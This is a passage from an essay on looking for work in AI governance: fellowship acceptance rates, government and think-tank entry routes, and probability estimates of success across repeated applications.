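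Some critics were more concerned with the recruitment message. One compared it to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are as good as advertised, people who drove across town for nothing will be annoyed and may not come back. The commenter had no objection to the advertising but wanted the restaurant to say how many tacos it had. Another commenter, who had a demanding job and small children, wanted to be told plainly whether employers could fill their jobs with young graduates of elite colleges.

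Defenders answered that a blunt warning might put off the few people whom employers are looking for. A critic thought this mattered little because the best applicants would not be noticeably worse if only a tenth as many people applied. A rough calculation suggests that they would be somewhat worse. If ability follows a bell curve and employers could measure it perfectly, the best of 1,000 applicants would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 100. If selection scores correlate with ability at only 0.5, the gain falls to a little under 0.4. That could still be valuable to an employer, but it requires 900 more applicants, and the calculation assumes that they are as good on average as the first 100.

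The better defence of the message is that the need extends well beyond these employers. Barnes pointed out that many useful jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. Some public bodies also need people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says the office needed more staff to meet its legal deadlines. The office can hire only EU citizens, and a researcher at a European think tank called the pool of AI experts with European nationality very small. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports a lack of technical expertise among US congressional staff, especially on the political right.

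An extra applicant for a London think tank does little to fill these gaps. The jobs require a certain citizenship, technical background or political affiliation, but not always seniority. Recruiters could be much more specific about these requirements. A European engineer interested in policy probably has far better prospects than the fellowship figures suggest, while a general call for more people mostly brings in more fellowship applicants.

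## What applicants are advised to do

People who cannot get a fellowship are usually told to gain experience outside the AI safety community, keep applying, and meanwhile do work that people in the field can see. Nearly all this advice comes from employers describing whom they want, or from job-seekers describing what helped them. The available figures cover acceptance rates, the time applications take and hiring by the US government, but apparently not whether people who follow the advice do better than people who don't.

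### Experience from outside the field

Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of employers in AI governance in 2023, and all of them wanted people who could write concrete proposals for governments or AI companies. Such people were scarce because few people can both judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and work out who in an institution would have to do what to carry it out. Several employers also wanted people who could work with little supervision. Experience in or near the relevant institution was very helpful but not strictly necessary.

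Some interviewees thought junior researchers knew too few facts, for example about how a particular government makes policy, how developers train AI systems, or how the US has regulated cybersecurity. They also thought juniors put too much effort into learning who is working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up and matters less in many hiring rounds. Knowing who is working on what is different from the "context" that employers find experienced outsiders lack.

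These interviews are more than three years old, but MATS Research heard something similar in late 2025. The few governance employers it spoke to said candidates mainly lacked direct government experience combined with knowledge of policy. Many technically strong applicants did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulators can do. Reading can teach only some of what they need, because people learn mostly through practice when to raise an issue or how to work with someone from the other party. MATS Research therefore rated a placement in a congressional office, agency or think tank far above a policy project done alone.

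80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* similarly advises people early in a policy career not to limit themselves to AI jobs. Many of the entry-level jobs it describes as worthwhile have nothing to do with AI, and a narrow AI job can be a poor choice if it keeps someone from making contacts and learning from the inside how policy works.

### Where newcomers can get it

Most of the practical guidance concerns the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Green card holders can get some congressional jobs, but with more difficulty. A policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD can let someone enter at a higher level.

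Citizens face a different problem because the government has been shrinking. It hired 263,433 people in 2024 and only 116,912 in 2025, while departures rose from about 193,000 to 348,000, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that probationary employees, most of whom are recent hires, left at a higher rate in 2025 than the workforce as a whole. ExecutiveGov describes a rule for fiscal 2026 that let agencies hire only one person for every four who left until their staffing plans were approved, with exemptions for areas such as national security.

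The administration now wants young people back. *'We're begging'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people under 30 make up 7% of the civil service but 23% of American workers, and that the transportation secretary told students in November 2026 that the government was "begging for people to come in". *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026), by Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, sets a target for at least 33% of outside hires in fiscal 2027 to be early in their careers. That would be nearly 39,000 people if outside hiring stays at its 2025 level.

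Few of these jobs will involve AI policy. The main entry-level recruitment drive covers finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement. Kupor also told agencies to reserve posts for specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity, and to put new posts outside the Washington area where they can. A future policy researcher, however, would make the most useful contacts in Washington. A separate scheme, the Tech Force, aimed to hire 1,000 technologists by the end of March 2026 at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). A young software engineer probably has a better chance of a federal job involving AI than a politics graduate does.

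Some fellowships place people directly in policy jobs. Horizon accepts both entry-level and senior candidates and pays from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year. TechCongress (2026) places technologists in congressional offices for a year, and 16 fellows started in January. Horizon has 35 places for 2026, which brings the total to 51, so even the best-known programmes for getting outside experience are small.

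State governments get less attention, but *The US AI policy landscape* lists major states among the places where people could have an outsized effect on AI. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *Talent Acquisition* page records 5,534 new hires in fiscal 2026, about a quarter of whom (roughly 1,400) were under 30. Very few of those 1,400 jobs are likely to have involved AI, but they could teach someone how a government agency works.

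Think tanks are the main option in Washington for people without US citizenship, since many of them hire foreigners. Junior staff learn to write for officials and work alongside colleagues who have moved in and out of government. Entry-level posts exist in 2026. For example, KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, is seeking an early-career writer to work on competition policy and generative AI (*Policy Analyst*), but the advert doesn't show how many people applied.

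Law takes longer to learn. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* mentions administrative law, which governs what agencies may do, as a subject worth knowing deeply, and Clarke's interviewees mentioned competition, privacy and product safety law. A lawyer trained in these fields can tell whether a regulator has the power to carry out a proposal. But an American law degree takes three years and is often very expensive, so it makes most sense for someone who would be content to practise law.

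Applicants can also look for employers that attract less competition. A commenter who replied to Ávila, the pseudonymous applicant with 18 rejections, had sent almost 30 applications after a master's degree, including to GovAI and Open Philanthropy. The commenter then got an offer from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, and thought its hiring round had been somewhat less competitive and that it was probably a better place to work at that stage than some of the others.

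### What the detour costs

Someone who starts a law degree in 2027 and then spends two years in an agency will be looking for an AI governance job in 2032. Anyone who expects governments to make the most important decisions about AI before then will think that is too late. The delay is less of a problem with a government job than with a degree, because the person may be able to influence policy while learning. The best jobs outside AI governance are probably those worth doing even if they never lead to a job in it.

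The experience may also count for less than people hope, because it rarely comes with a reference from someone AI safety employers know. People who take this route should therefore keep some connection with the field, for instance by working on a paper with a researcher those employers know.

Many people cannot take the detour. *Thank You For Your Time* (2024) reports a survey of 91 people seeking jobs at effective altruist organisations in several cause areas, and interviews with 19 of them. Several interviewees were running out of savings. One had no reliable computer and could apply only from work. Others could not move to Britain or the United States, where many of the organisations are. The respondents came from online groups for job-seekers and effective altruists, so the survey probably under-represents people who found work quickly.

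Horizon (2026) offers a partial remedy, an accelerator programme in which it will consider funding of up to $100,000 per participant for things like unpaid or badly paid policy work, courses and moving to Washington. Applicants do not need to have an offer already, but the programme is itself selective.

No published data seem to show that outside experience raises a person's chance of getting an AI governance job. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate* advert comes closest, stating that the fellowship has placed more than 80 people since 2022, that every fellow gets a placement, and that a large majority stay in policy or public service. But Horizon chose these people for their promise, and many might have built policy careers anyway. Without a comparison with applicants it narrowly rejected, the case for outside experience rests on what employers say they want.

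### The odds after many rejections

By June 2024, Ávila had received three acceptances and about nine more rejections, on top of the original 18. That is a success rate of about 10%, much higher than the acceptance rates of most programmes on Ávila's list. Ávila had been applying mostly to prestigious programmes, but had promised to widen the search after the advice about less competitive employers. That may explain the change, but Ávila did not name the three acceptances, so they may not have been in governance. By contrast, a commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* who had three doctorates and had co-founded a national effective altruism group reported almost 50 applications in two years without an offer.

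If each application has a 3% chance of success and the results are independent, an applicant who sends 20 has a 54% chance (0.97^20) of being rejected every time and a 46% chance of getting at least one offer.

That is too optimistic for most people, because programmes look for similar things, and an applicant who is weak for one is often weak for others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 5.5% chance each time and the other half have 0.5%. The average is still 3%, but the share who get at least one offer from 20 applications falls to about 39%, with about 68% of the stronger half and 10% of the weaker half getting one.

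The time involved differs even more. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on its 2023 form, but 17 fellows who answered a later survey reported an average of 6.8 hours, with a range from 1 to 20. All 17 had been accepted, so they may have spent longer than most applicants. At 6.8 hours each, 20 applications would take 136 hours, not counting work tests or interviews, although applicants can reuse answers to make later applications quicker.

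| Chance per application | At least one offer from 20 | Average hours of form-filling per offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 68% | 124 |
| 3% | 46% | 227 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 1,360 |

Applicants don't know at first which half they belong to, but they can gradually infer it from their results. In this example, someone with one rejection still has a 2.9% chance with the next application, so a single rejection is almost no evidence of being in the weaker half, especially given how much luck selection involves. After 20 rejections the chance falls to 1.8%, because the odds are then about three to one that the applicant belongs to the weaker half.

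Applicants can learn more from the stage at which they are rejected than from the number of rejections. A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* suggested estimating the chance of an offer from past results. Someone who has reached the final stage once in ten similar applications, with five candidates left, has about a 2% chance (1/10 × 1/5), though an estimate based on one success is very rough. People who regularly reach the last stage have good reason to continue. Those who have failed 20 first rounds should probably change their application or the jobs they apply for.

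### Whether to apply when unsure

Employers and career advisers often tell people to apply even if they doubt they are suitable. Siobhan Ball wrote that if she were hiring, she might instead tell anyone not confident of their fit to "save yourself the trouble". She later called this hyperbole, but still thought that people who doubt their fit may be the best judges of it.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours disagreed. She thought some people's underconfidence has little to do with their ability, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out. She added that adverts mislead applicants about what matters, because specific skills are easier to describe than the good judgement and organisation that had often excited her most in candidates. Neither she nor Ball had data on how well people predict their own results.

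The advice also suits employers better than applicants. An employer gains from every good candidate in the pool and spends only a little time reading each failed application, while the applicant spends hours preparing it. One commenter described accepting invitations to apply for jobs that seemed far out of reach, then being rejected at the first stage without feedback. Ball suggested that employers who encourage a particular person to apply should move that person straight to the interview or work test.

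Much of the disagreement stems from the length of the form. The commenter who suggested the estimate above also compared costs and benefits. A 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000 is worth $200. If the first form takes an hour and the applicant values an hour at $20, applying is clearly worthwhile. Completing every stage might take 40 hours and cost $800 (the commenter's figure of $400 seems to be a slip), but most people never get that far. If one in ten gets past the form, the average cost is about $100.

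If the form takes 6.8 hours, the first stage alone costs $136. Someone with a 1% chance still comes out slightly ahead at that point, but someone with a 0.5% chance loses. Ball objected that nobody can know these probabilities and that people who need to pay bills will apply anyway. She is right that the figures are guesses, but they still suggest that unsure applicants should try the short forms freely and save the long ones for places where they have a particular reason to expect success.

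Pivotal tells people with a plausible fit that applying is usually worth it. Pivotal wants applicants, but it has also shortened its main form, which now takes most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. At its acceptance rate of about 3%, spending an hour and a half on an application would be worthwhile even if a place were worth only $2,000 to the applicant.

### Work that other people can see

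Several people interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* felt they had made more progress through what they called side doors than through open applications. They had started projects, volunteered, freelanced, or written articles on subjects they wanted to work on. Some got more interviews after spending less time on applications and more on contacting people, for example by asking researchers to comment on a draft. But these people were still looking for work, so their experience shows at most that side doors lead to interviews. One said that even offers to volunteer met with little interest. Several thought large conferences were important for meeting people but had not found them useful themselves.

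Public writing is the better-supported option for people who want to do research. Clarke's interviewees said that poor writing held some juniors back and that writing is easier to improve than reasoning. A short paper also gives an employer something to judge besides a CV. It could examine, for example, which existing powers a regulator could use against an unsafe AI system. Governments regularly invite the public to comment on proposed rules, which gives newcomers a specific question, a deadline and readers who need the answer.

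However, a paper that nobody reads will not lead to a reference, so a modest project with a respected researcher may help an applicant more than an ambitious one done alone. The researcher also gives the applicant an honest opinion of their work, which rejection emails almost never provide.

### Setting a limit

The people interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* had been searching for between one month and three years, averaging four months. Nobody has tested when it is best to stop. In the example with two kinds of applicant, the average time per offer rises from 227 hours at the start to about 375 after 20 rejections, and keeps rising with each one. It is therefore reasonable to set a limit of around 20 serious applications, or a fixed number of months' savings, as long as the applicant chooses it beforehand and makes an exception if they regularly reach final rounds. The limit matters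 much less to people who can apply while employed.

People who stop applying can still help with the problem. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours told Ball that "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating part of the salary, remains a good option. Another commenter suggested, with little confidence, taking a well-paid and harmless job now, preferably in AI, and using the skills and money to do good later. One advantage of donating is that nobody has to supervise the donor. Political donations can be risky for people who still hope to work in government, because many policy jobs in Washington are partisan and a record of giving to one party can count against them with the other.
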